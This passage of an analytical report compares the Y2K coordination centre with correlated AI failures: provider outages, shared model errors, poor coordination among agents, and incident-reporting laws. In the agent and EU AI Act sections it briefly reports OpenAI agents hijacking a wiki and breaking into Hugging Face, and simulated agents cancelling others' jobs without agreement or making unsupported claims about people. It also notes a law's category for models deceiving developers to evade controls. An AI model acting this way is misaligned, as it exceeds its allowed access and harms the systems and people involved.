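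This is good evidence that the ICC could handle a quiet weekend. The government had built it to deal with many yellow and red reports at once, which it never had to do.

### The faults that people found

By the end of February the Senate committee knew of hundreds of computer problems since the date change. Organisations had corrected most of them quickly, and none had caused serious disruption.

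One of the most significant failures affected military intelligence. Shortly after midnight Greenwich time, a ground station could no longer process information from a satellite system, although the satellites were working. The Defense Department switched to backup procedures, which covered its most important needs but not its full peacetime workload, and restored the ground station on 3 January.

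Another fault stopped wind shear warning equipment at eight sites, including Chicago, Atlanta and Denver. Wind shear is a sudden change in wind that can endanger aircraft. Staff took between five minutes and a little over two hours to restart the equipment, for which the Federal Aviation Administration had no backup. Willemssen said the failure could have affected flights if the weather had been severe.

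Some of the other faults were:

| Service | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Clock synchronisation failed at several utilities | Minor |
| Nuclear power | Faults in non-safety systems at seven plants | Minor and quickly fixed |
| Emergency calls in Charlotte, North Carolina | The system broke down during Y2K testing on 29 December | Not recorded |
| Navajo Nation police | Seven of eight dispatch servers failed | Staff dispatched officers manually; all servers working by 19 January |
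| Unemployment benefits in Florida and Kentucky | Telephone systems rejected claims from people with earnings in 1999 | Fewer than about 150 people had to post their claims |

At Oak Ridge, a nuclear weapons site in Tennessee, one part of a system for tracking nuclear material began naming files with four-digit years. The software that transferred the files still expected two digits, so the transfer failed. The same mismatch could occur between a bank and its insurer if they had chosen different repairs. The system did not normally run at weekends, but staff tested it on the weekend of the date change, found the fault and moved the data on magnetic tape until they had fixed it.

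The committee could not show that the Y2K fault had caused every item on its list. It listed a 30-minute power cut in Carson City, Nevada, and a loss of long-distance telephone service across much of central Montana that lasted about three hours, but gave no cause for either. It attributed trouble with emergency calls in Minneapolis on 30 January to a system upgrade. The list therefore probably includes some faults unrelated to dates, and it omits many real date faults.

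### Why the record is incomplete

Companies had little to gain from reporting a fault that customers had not noticed, and the government could not make them report it. On 3 January Koskinen said that some private companies were probably having minor problems and not telling the ICC.

AP's *Y2K Hubbub Largely Forgotten* (2000) suggests how much could be missing. Leon Kappelman, a professor who had helped businesses assess their Y2K risks, said that one major telecommunications company had 100 Y2K errors in the first week of January, but fixed them quickly and its customers never noticed. The worldwide list of faults that Koskinen mentioned in *What Happened to Y2K?* on 18 January had only about 90 entries. Kappelman did not name the company, so nobody else could check his figure, but it is plausible for a large company with thousands of systems.

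Organisations also used the weekend to find faults before they caused harm. Banks and exchanges tested their systems and connections before they reopened, and federal agencies inspected their buildings. As a result, many faults never reduced service and so never reached the ICC's threshold.

According to figures Umpleby reports from a conference of Y2K managers in late January, 80% of failures were insignificant, 16% briefly interrupted service and 4% interrupted it significantly. He gives neither the number of failures nor the method of counting them. If the percentages are roughly right, green could have been the correct status for about four in five failures.

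Information from abroad was even less detailed. Koskinen described the embassies' reports as a user's view of whether services such as power and telephones were working. Embassy staff could tell whether the power was on, but not how many faults the local power company had fixed that night.

The missing faults matter most for studying common-mode failures, because a hundred harmless faults in one make of equipment would be a useful warning about the next failure.

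### An unusually easy weekend for the power grid

The quiet date change is also weak evidence about cascades, because few failures were serious enough to start one, and extra staff and manual operation helped contain the failures that did occur. FEMA alone had about 800 employees on duty.

Low demand for electricity helped too. Umpleby heard that consumption had fallen to a third of its normal level because so much equipment was switched off. Some power equipment failed, but other plants supplied the missing electricity, so customers did not lose power.

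NERC's figures imply an annual peak demand of about 734,000 megawatts. A 15% loss of capacity would have left 710,000 megawatts, nearly twice what customers needed at New Year but less than the annual peak.

A fault that would have caused power cuts on that day could therefore have passed almost unnoticed on 1 January. Links between industries could also have gone unnoticed. For example, nobody learns how long telephone exchanges can run without electricity if the supply stays on.

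### The argument over keeping the centre

In July 1999 Senator Bennett asked whether it was wise to spend $40 million to $50 million on a centre that would operate so briefly. Koskinen and other officials answered that the money was also an investment in watching for attacks on computer networks, according to Government Executive's *Feds draw lessons for computer security from Y2K*. Koskinen said the nation's infrastructure would "continually be vulnerable to attack", and the National Security Council would use the ICC's lessons in a wider security plan.

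By early 2000 Bennett wanted to keep the centre. In February attackers flooded well-known websites with traffic, and President Clinton asked technology companies to help protect the country's infrastructure. AT&T, Cisco and KPMG, which had helped build the ICC, offered to pay for a year of its operations if the government paid to host it.

OMB, the White House budget office, closed it anyway. Britt and Dorobek (2000), in *Y2K center closes; calls for IT security site go unheeded*, give the reasons of Sally Katzen, counselor to OMB's director:

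- The government had always planned to close the ICC after the leap day.
- FEMA had lent some of the equipment and expected to receive much of the rest. The president's budget relied on this, so FEMA would otherwise have been short of money.
- The date change was a single event at a known time, whereas computer security was a different and much harder problem.
- The ICC had succeeded because of the partnerships behind it, which did not depend on a particular building.

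The first reason is mostly fair. Koskinen had told senators in July that only a small staff would remain until June 2000, and had promised to pass on lessons rather than keep the centre open. But senators had also heard officials call the centre an investment in security, so they could reasonably have expected more of it to survive.

The second is weak. FEMA received equipment worth about $4 million, including 300 computers and 16 flat-screen monitors. This was about 8% of the ICC's cost, and the government could have found the money elsewhere if it had wanted to keep the centre.

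Katzen's third reason is the best. Agencies could lend the ICC their staff because everyone knew which weekend mattered, but a watch for attacks has to continue all year. The ICC also relied on operators to notice and report trouble, which is harder when a skilled intruder is trying to stay hidden. Later that year, OMB similarly told GAO that security threats changed rapidly and that methods that had worked for Y2K might not work for security.

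People on both sides agreed with her about the partnerships. Koskinen, who said nobody had asked him about the ICC's future, also thought the partnerships had mattered more than who sat where. The critics feared they would fade if people no longer had a place to meet.

The three companies may have hoped for further business, but a trial year under their offer would have been a fairly cheap way to learn whether agencies and industries would keep sending people and reports without a deadline. An unnamed industry official complained that the companies had received no answer until it was too late. Katzen said she had asked the companies to say exactly what they wanted to do and was waiting to hear back.

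In June, Kind said publicly that the government had missed a "golden opportunity" to use the ICC as a model for other joint work such as infrastructure protection. Dorobek's *Y2K center director laments what might have been* also reports that Kind was pleased with the centre, which he said had been on time and under budget. He had an obvious interest in its reputation, but his main claim was the modest one that it had got organisations to work together that normally did not.

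### When it closed

Reports variously date the centre's closure to March, May and June. Nextgov's *Year 2000 center closing shop* (2000) announced it for 31 March, the same day the President's Council closed, and AP later gave March as well. Britt and Dorobek wrote in May that OMB was dismantling the centre that month. In June, Nextgov's *One last Y2K lesson* said it "officially closes this month".

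These dates probably refer to different stages of the closure. The ICC had stopped full operations on 7 January and resumed them only for the leap day, from 28 February to 1 March. Most likely, it closed as a working centre on 31 March, workers dismantled it in May, and the last formalities followed in June. By December George W. Bush's transition team was using the space.

### What survived

FEMA distributed the equipment among its offices and planned to use some of it at disaster sites. "We're not re-creating another command center," its spokesman said. FEMA and the states were also considering whether to use the ICC's reporting system for other emergencies.

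Information Sharing and Analysis Centers took over the exchange of information with industry. In each center, companies in one industry share warnings about threats and weaknesses. By mid-June 2000, finance and telecommunications each had a center, and officials expected several more by the end of the year, according to Willemssen.

Unlike the ICC, these centres were permanent and could deal with weaknesses before anything failed, but each served a single industry. If a bank and a telephone company had the same faulty equipment, their reports would go to different centres and somebody would have to compare them, whereas the ICC's desks for those two industries had at least been in the same building.

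In 2003 the new Department of Homeland Security took over FEMA and the main functions of the three agencies that had shared the ICC's desk for computer attacks. This reunited much of the government's side, but the industries kept their separate centres.

Some of the most useful information for finding common-mode failures stayed with individual companies. In the summer of 2000, a supplier warned International Paper about defective circuit boards. Supervisors at the company's mill in Franklin, Virginia, used their Y2K surveys to find the boards quickly throughout the plant. The surveys listed the mill's parts and their locations, information the ICC had never collected nationwide.

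## How failures of AI systems could coincide

The supplier that warned International Paper about its circuit boards had probably sold the same boards to other factories. Companies can share AI models even more closely, because thousands of them can rent one model that runs in the same few data centres. AI failures could hit many organisations together in three ways:

- A shared supplier stops working. On 3 September 2026 Duke University had trouble with both ChatGPT and Claude, according to Duke OIT's *AI* (2026), a notice from its IT office.
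- Similar models make the same mistake. If twenty employers screen applications with similar models, all twenty may turn down the same person.
- Agents spread an error by acting on each other's output. An agent is an AI model that takes actions for a user, such as booking a room or changing a file. If one agent enters a wrong date in a shared calendar, others may plan around it.

Suppliers have already failed on a large scale. Researchers have measured shared mistakes mostly in tests. There is still little public evidence of ordinary errors spreading between different organisations' AI agents.

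### When a shared supplier stops working

The July 2024 CrowdStrike outage shows how one supplier can disrupt many industries at once, although it was not an AI failure. CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software that monitors computers for attacks. On 19 July it sent out a faulty update. The company later blamed the fault on several shortcomings, chiefly a mismatch in the software's inputs (The Hacker News, 2024). Falcon runs at the innermost level of Windows, so its failure crashed the whole computer, and many computers crashed again each time they restarted.

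CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then more than eight million devices had crashed, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. That was under 1% of all Windows machines, according to a Microsoft estimate in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. The crashes still took television stations off the air, disrupted airlines and led hospitals to cancel appointments, according to The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown*. Recovery took much longer than 78 minutes because a computer that keeps restarting cannot easily download a correction. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reported that about 99% of the company's Windows sensors were back online on 29 July, ten days after the update.

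The CrowdStrike outage was a common-mode failure, because every computer crashed on its own copy of the same faulty file. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that the outage hit no part of the financial industry harder than the others and did consumers little harm. Firms that had mapped their important services, and the resources behind them, could decide which to restore first, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes insights on operational resilience after CrowdStrike outage* (2024). The FCA had told firms in its rules to prepare this way, so it had some interest in finding that the preparation worked, but the finding is plausible.

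Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing, had a different kind of failure. According to the company's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the internet address of a database service in northern Virginia disappeared shortly before midnight Pacific time on 19 October 2025. Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but by then other AWS services that relied on the database were having problems. The system that manages physical servers had lost its connection to many of them, and became so overloaded while reconnecting that it made no progress. Engineers had no established procedure for this. The disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours.

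The effects reached Britain, where Financial Institutions News reported trouble with Lloyds Banking Group's online services, the London Stock Exchange Group's data services and the tax authority's website. A minister told Parliament that the Home Office, the driver licensing agency and the department that pays benefits were also affected (Parallel Parliament, *Amazon Web Services*, 2025). The mobile operator VodafoneThree said its networks worked normally but some of its apps and websites did not, according to The Independent.

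The British government knew that banks relied on AWS. Computer Weekly reported that the Treasury had been able since January 2025 to designate such suppliers as critical, but had not yet designated AWS. Some more specific dependencies were harder to see. For about an hour and a half, customers in every region who used one kind of login could not query Redshift, an AWS data service, because a defect made it look up their user groups in Virginia. Even a company that had chosen to keep its data in Europe could have lost access.

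AI providers depend on suppliers too. On 23 July 2026, some users of ChatGPT and of other companies' products built on OpenAI's models had errors for nearly seven hours. OpenAI traced the problem to an infrastructure provider whose maintenance system had removed network routes by mistake. When traffic began to recover, the provider's automatic defences against attacks blocked some of it, which caused a second wave of errors.

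| | CrowdStrike, July 2024 | AWS, October 2025 | OpenAI, 23 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Faulty update to security software | Two automated programs interfered with each other | Maintenance error at OpenAI's supplier |
| Who had trouble | Airlines, hospitals, broadcasters, financial firms | Banks, government departments, market data, games | ChatGPT users and companies that build on OpenAI's models |
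| Duration | Update live for 78 minutes; about ten days to near-full recovery | About 14.5 hours | 6 hours 42 minutes |
| Was the dependence known? | Each customer knew it ran Falcon | In general, but some links to Virginia were hidden | OpenAI knew; its public account does not name the supplier |

The last gap makes it harder to foresee the next failure. A bank that rents models from OpenAI and another company cannot tell from OpenAI's account whether the two companies rely on the same infrastructure provider.

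### Three AI providers on one morning

On 3 September 2026, the AI services ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok had trouble at the same time. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that Claude's errors began at about 13:23 UTC and Grok's at 13:30, yet it calls Grok the earliest confirmed failure. A seven-minute gap on status pages is weak evidence of which service failed first, since companies may take different amounts of time to notice a problem.

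According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), ChatGPT's first period of errors lasted from about 14:43 to 15:17, and OpenAI later recorded a second one. Claude's problems ended by 16:16. Grok was down for 3 hours and 37 minutes, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. All three therefore had problems at the same time for at least 34 minutes, and for longer if ChatGPT's second period overlapped with the other outages. Some people also reported problems with Google's Gemini, but Google recorded no incident.

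There is good reason to suspect that the failures of Claude and Grok had a shared cause. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* reports that SpaceXAI blamed its data centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners", which it did not name. A SpaceX stock-market filing, quoted by Willison (2026) in May, had already disclosed that Anthropic was one such partner and would pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity at two SpaceX data centres. Anyone who read the filing could have learned, more than three months before the outage, that Claude relied partly on a competitor's computers. But Anthropic attributed its trouble only to an infrastructure issue, and no company has confirmed that the Memphis failure caused it.

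OpenAI blamed a routing error for ChatGPT's failure. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* reported that some people on X suggested users of Claude and Grok had moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. Such a cascade, in which a backup fails because too many people need it at once, could happen, but nothing OpenAI has said about the routing error supports that explanation.

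The timing alone does not show whether the incidents had a shared cause, because the expected overlap depends on how often each service has trouble. If each had trouble 1% of the time, independently of the others, all three would have trouble together for about half a minute a year. The 34 minutes would then be some 65 years' worth, which would strongly suggest a shared cause. But the 1% is a guess and may be too low, since some of these incidents only caused errors for some users, and such incidents may be more common than full outages. At 3%, the expected overlap is 14 minutes a year, and 34 minutes is only about two and a half years' worth. Outages may also cluster in working hours, when demand is high and engineers make changes, which would make overlaps more likely.

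An analyst told ITPro that when providers fail together without a clear cause, companies cannot judge how concentrated their dependencies are or how likely another joint failure is. The cause made little difference to Duke's IT office that day, because two suppliers had trouble at once and neither could stand in for the other.

### When models make the same mistake

Nine British hospitals gave women wrong results in 2000 because they used the same laboratory program. Even AI models from different companies can make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens with the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.

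The study used models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it took the questions both had answered wrongly and counted how often they had chosen the same wrong answer. On a question with four options, two models picking at random among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time. Most questions on the Hugging Face leaderboard had ten options, which makes a chance match much less likely.

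| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, on average | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard gave the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict, as did 97.5% of pairs on Helm. Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, did so even more often. On Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

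When two models were both wrong, more accurate models were also more likely to give the same wrong answer. In the statistical model that Kim and colleagues fitted to the Helm data, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same answer on about 60% of the questions they both get wrong. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure rises to about 74% (0.602 + 0.055 + 0.054 + 0.026). A user who adds a second good model as a check therefore gets less protection than their low error rates suggest, because the second model will often approve a wrong answer that it would have given itself.

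Chance is a rather low baseline, however, because some wrong answers are tempting, and people fall for them too. An answer key can also contain mistakes, in which case two models that both give the true answer count as sharing an error. This would happen most often with the most accurate models. Some of the agreement therefore comes from the questions rather than from similarity between the models. The 60% figure also measures only how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong.

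Kim and colleagues cite two other studies from the same period. Goel and colleagues used a different measure of similarity and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Wenger and Kenett found that models' responses to creative tasks resemble each other much more than people's do. All three studies tested models available by 2025, and developers have since replaced the leading ones with much stronger models. The trend suggests that the newer models may share more of their remaining errors, but no one can tell how many from the 2025 figures.

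In a third dataset, closer to a real hiring decision, twenty models rated how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions. Their errors, measured against human ratings, were again correlated. Kim and colleagues then simulated a market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants for similar jobs. If 20 employers chose independently and at random, only 0.75^20, or about 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of this overlap is reasonable, since twenty good recruiters would also agree that some applicants were unsuitable. But if the models underrate an applicant for the same bad reason, every employer can reject that person by mistake.

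These tests use exam questions, so they don't measure the risk to a power grid or a bank, where an engineer may review the model's answer, a limit may cap how much money a program can move, and a relay may disconnect a faulty line whatever the software recommends. The tests also don't show whether failures would happen at the same time. If several banks' models misjudge the same kind of loan, the losses may build up over months as applications arrive. For the mistakes to happen together, an event such as a sudden fall in the stock market must require all the models to answer the same question at once. To estimate that risk, a researcher would need to know which models the banks use, for which decisions, and what happens after a model gives its answer.

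### When agents act on each other's output

Automated programs do not have to be intelligent to mislead each other. The AWS failure began with two copies of an ordinary program, each of which could update the list of addresses for the database service:

1. The first copy checked that its list was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusual delays.
2. The second copy meanwhile put a newer list into use.
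3. The first copy finally applied its own list, which was now out of date, and overwrote the newer one. Its earlier check no longer meant anything.
4. The second copy cleaned up by deleting very old lists, including the one that the first copy had just put into use. All the addresses disappeared, and people had to repair the damage by hand.

AI agents can get into similar trouble when they share a calendar, a budget or an order. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single agent that served everybody, called a coordinator, with a team in which each person had a separate agent. They tested up to five models on 77 scenarios in four simulated settings, normally running each scenario 20 times per arrangement. The scenarios created mild conflicts. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers had more work for their agents to run overnight than their shared budget allowed.

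Teams did worse than coordinators in all four settings. These are the results for two Claude models, with teams whose agents could send each other messages:

| Setting and measure | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared research budget, share of best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue of software changes, share of best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
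| Clinic, urgent patient seen and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, agents placed a group order or booking, and one person had a particular request, such as eating early because of a medicine. Coordinators honoured the request about twice as often as teams did. The request had gone out to the agent that placed the order in 94% to 99% of cases, but that agent had received it before ordering in only 47% to 67%, so it often acted on out-of-date information, as happened at AWS.

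In the budget setting, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other people's jobs without agreement about four to seven times per run. In the clinic, where agents could also leave notes on patients' records, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages than with them.

These results are good evidence that agents with separate users can coordinate badly, but they do not show an error spreading from agent to agent. The closest finding is that, in the group orders, an agent made at least one unsupported claim about a person in 58% of Opus 5 runs and 53% of Sonnet 5 runs. Another agent could act on such a claim, but Paliskara and colleagues did not establish that the claims made the results worse. They also used Opus 5 to identify the claims, including in its own runs, and did not check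 its classifications against human judgement.

They also cite two incidents outside the laboratory, in which groups of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Groups of agents can therefore seriously harm real systems. But these agents belonged to one company and shared the goal of solving a security task, so the incidents are weak evidence of whether a bank's agent would pass on a mistake from a supplier's agent. Some of the agents might also have behaved alike without contact because they ran on the same or similar models.

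### How the hazard differs from the Y2K fault

People preparing for Y2K knew that programs storing years as two digits were suspect, and programmers could search for them. An AI model's mistakes do not come from a recognisable line of code, so a developer has to find them by setting the model tasks and checking the results. Kim and colleagues' method can reveal where two models share an error, but only on questions with known answers. It is easier to foresee that suppliers will fail than to foresee a particular failure. By 2023 outside suppliers were already the leading cause of the operational incidents that firms reported to the FCA, according to the FCA's *CrowdStrike outage*. But AWS described its own defect as latent, meaning that it was in the system before anything triggered it.

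The date change also gave everyone a deadline. The AWS defect did harm only when one program was unusually slow while another was cleaning up, so nobody could have known the date in advance. Some AI risks do have known dates. When a developer announces that a new model will replace an old one, customers can test their systems before they switch, and they know that many others will switch at about the same time. But suppliers make many changes on their own schedule. On 25 July 2026, two days after its longer outage, OpenAI caused another with an incompatible configuration update, which disrupted logins and other functions for about 85 minutes in total. Like the CrowdStrike update, it was a routine change by the supplier rather than the launch of a new product.

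Engineers could test for Y2K by setting a clock forward, but no single setting reproduces the conditions under which an AI model might fail. A company can easily imitate an outage, though, by switching off its connection to a supplier and seeing whether it can carry on, much as American power companies practised running the grid without telephones. OpenAI plans more tests of its recovery from the loss of a region, and AWS is building tests for the server system that became overloaded. Financial Institutions News' *FCA publishes lessons for operational resilience post-CrowdStrike* reports that the FCA advised firms to test updates before using them and to consider releasing them to one group of users at a time. Phased releases might limit the crashes from a bad update to a few thousand computers instead of eight million.

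Teams of AI agents can also be tested, but the tests take more computation and are less conclusive than tests of date routines. Running 74 of the scenarios from *Worse Together* once each with a team of Opus 5 agents requires processing about 3.4 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The results also vary from run to run, so one success proves little, whereas a date routine that handled 1 January 2000 correctly in a test would do the same on the day, provided nobody changed it.

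Most Y2K repairs also lasted. The cheaper ones had a time limit, since a program that reads 00 to 19 as the 2000s will read 20 as 1920, but that limit was known in advance. Repairs to AI systems are more likely to need repeating. A customer who has found wording that stops a model from making a certain mistake has to check it again when the developer changes the model. Even with ordinary software, earlier tests can miss problems in a later update. CrowdStrike relied on testing done in March when it released its July 2024 update, and that testing had not caught the problem with the new content.

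A repair that works for one task may fail for another. In *Worse Together*, adding a lead agent improved the teams that shared a research budget, while letting only a lead place the group orders made almost no difference. Software that blocked an agent from ordering until it had read its messages did help with the orders. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 orders with this block, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% of those they reran unchanged.

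Rehearsals have a similar limit because they test only the failures their planners chose. A company that switches off Claude and moves its work to ChatGPT shows it can survive the loss of one provider, but on the morning of 3 September it would have needed a way to work without either.

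## AI incident reports and supplier registers in 2026

In late 2026, a fault in one AI model could have caused small errors at a bank, a power company and a telephone company without any public authority finding out. Some laws required AI developers to report serious incidents, but ordinary mistakes were far too minor to qualify. European banks and insurers had to keep registers of the technology companies they relied on. These registers could reveal suppliers that many financial firms shared, but they did not cover other industries or record which AI model a firm used.

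Laws requiring AI incident reports are new. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that in July 2025 only China and the European Union had made these reports compulsory for general-purpose AI, which can do many different tasks. California and New York have since passed their own laws.

### Reports about catastrophes

California's SB 53, a law that took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to frontier developers, which are companies that train AI models with more than 10^26 calculations. It does not cover smaller models, even those that many companies rent.

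A frontier developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law counts four events as critical safety incidents:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or steals or changes them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
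- A catastrophic risk causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and so shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that "catastrophic risk" covers only certain kinds of danger and has a threshold of fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. The dangers include cyberattacks that a model carries out without human oversight and help with making weapons. If a model misjudged borrowers and banks lost $2 billion, the loss would pass the threshold but probably wouldn't be a reportable incident, because the cause was an ordinary mistake.

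New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The final version, signed in March 2026, brought some key definitions into line with California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). According to IRMI, an insurance publisher, a report must contain the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident was associated with the developer's internal use of the model. California requires the same four items.

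Neither state requires developers to name the affected industries or the model's other users. A developer could include this information in the description, but a report without it would still be complete.

California's reports also reach few readers. CalMatters (2025) reported that the public cannot obtain them through records requests. The state will share them with legislators and the governor, but may first remove what companies call trade secrets. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the Office of Emergency Services to send the Legislature a yearly report, first due on 1 January 2027. This report must combine the incidents and leave out names, so it can show whether incidents are becoming more common but cannot warn other users of a faulty model.

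New York may be better placed to connect reports from different sources. Its new AI office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's banks and insurers. If a developer and a bank reported trouble in the same week, the department would receive both reports. But other agencies regulate power and telephone companies.

Members of the public can report incidents in both states. Sidley's copy of the California bill shows that the state's reporting system was meant for the public as well as developers. An employee of a power company could therefore send a warning about a model. The state may review such a report but does not have to.

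### Europe's two reporting duties

The EU's AI Act uses a broader trigger. DLA Piper (2025) quotes its definition of a serious incident, which covers a malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. It also covers "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. A two-hour power cut would be serious for many people but hard to call irreversible.

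The companies that have to report such incidents are providers of high-risk AI systems, like software for hiring staff or judging loan applications, and developers of the largest general-purpose models.

| Law | Who reports | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 72 hours, from January 2027 | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
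| AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of the systems | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | The authority in the country where the incident occurred |
| AI Act, largest general-purpose models | Developers of the models | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office |

Officials have explicitly described only one of the four duties, the one for high-risk systems, as a way to find patterns. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) says that this duty should create a system that warns authorities early of harmful patterns. Such a system would be useful for finding common-mode failures.

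But the system was not yet in operation in late 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems whose uses are listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The reporting duty is in a different chapter of the Act, but it has little to apply to until those rules take effect. The law firm Pinsent Masons listed incident reporting among the duties that lawmakers had agreed to delay.

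Even then, many systems will be exempt. If a private company's system was already on the market before the new date, the Act will cover it only if its design changes significantly afterward. It is not obvious whether a routine update to the system's model would count. In power networks, AI is high-risk only if it is a safety component, and the July regulation excludes software whose sole purpose is to help users, automate work or improve efficiency.

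The reports may also go to different authorities. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft guidance* says the guidance explains how the AI Act's reporting duty fits with existing rules for finance, network security and critical infrastructure. If a company already has an equivalent duty under those rules, the AI Act requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights to the AI authority. This saves companies from reporting twice, but an AI authority looking for patterns would not directly receive some of the reports about banks and infrastructure.

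The reporting duty for the largest general-purpose models is already in force, and the National Law Review confirms that the July regulation did not delay it. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says the Commission has published a reporting template and assured developers that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. American companies wanted similar reassurance before they would talk about Y2K. The EU's code of practice for these developers asks them to identify the model involved and the people or groups harmed. The AI Office can therefore learn which model failed, but it still has to find out who else was using it.

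The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was an early test of incident reporting under the EU AI Act. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in. It argues that this incident was reportable but that similar ones in future may not be.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent incidents: how many there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed. These were basic questions, and the Commission asked them four months after the break-in.

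### A register of who supplies Europe's banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, known as DORA, has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Each firm must keep a register of its contracts for technology services and give it to its supervisor. Suppose a bank rents software that reads loan documents. Its register would include the following:

| Subject | What the bank records |
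|---|---|
| Supplier | Name, identification number, country, parent company and yearly cost |
| Contract | Type of service, start and end dates, and where the supplier stores the data |
| Function | The activity that needs the service, whether it is critical, and how soon it must be working again after a failure |
| Replacement | How hard the supplier would be to replace, and whether the bank has an exit plan and an alternative |
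| Supply chain | Subcontractors behind the service, and their place in the chain |

This register is close to a dependency map for one industry. It records how urgently each function is needed and what substitutes exist, details missing from the published descriptions of Britain's 1998 map. All firms use the same form, so supervisors can sort the entries by supplier. A similar search could have shown how many Medicare contractors relied on Highland Community Bank.

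European supervisors have already combined the registers. On 18 November 2025 the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and markets published a list of critical technology providers. The authorities began with the data in the registers (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). The list has 19 companies (HSF Kramer, *European Supervisory Authorities reveal first CTPPs under DORA*). They include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as well as data centre operators and telecommunications companies (TLT, *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*). The EU authorities can now examine these suppliers directly.

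The EU compared a whole industry's suppliers within a year of DORA taking effect. Neither international Y2K group in finance had done that.

### What the registers miss about AI

The 2025 list did not include OpenAI or Anthropic, but banks may still have used the two developers' models extensively. Many companies reach these models through a cloud provider such as Microsoft or Amazon, so a register may show only the cloud contract.

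Firms have to list only the subcontractors that effectively underpin a service supporting a critical or important function. If a bank uses a model to approve payments, the model's developer should therefore appear in the register even when the bank gets the model through a cloud company. If staff use the same model to draft letters to customers, the register may show only the cloud company, even though a mistake in those letters could affect thousands of people.

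The form also has no category for AI. It divides technology services into 19 types, such as data analysis, software licences and cloud software, and a rented AI model could fall under several of them. It has no field for a model's name or version either. A supervisor could use the register to find every bank that contracts directly with a given developer, but not to tell which of those banks had received a particular update.

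Two banks can also make the same mistakes when they use models from different developers, as the studies of shared errors found. The register would list two suppliers, so the banks would look independent.

The registers are also only as current as firms keep them, and supervisors normally collect them once a year. Annual collection is adequate for deciding which suppliers are critical, but during an incident a supervisor would have to ask firms for newer information. The register would help the supervisor decide which firms to ask.

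In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, an international group of central banks, finance ministries and regulators, reported in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* that most financial authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring how firms used AI. They had gaps in their data and no agreed definitions, which made results hard to compare. If one country's survey counts an old credit-scoring program as AI and another's counts only chatbots, the combined total is little help in estimating how many firms rely on the same model.

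### Power and telephone companies have no equivalent

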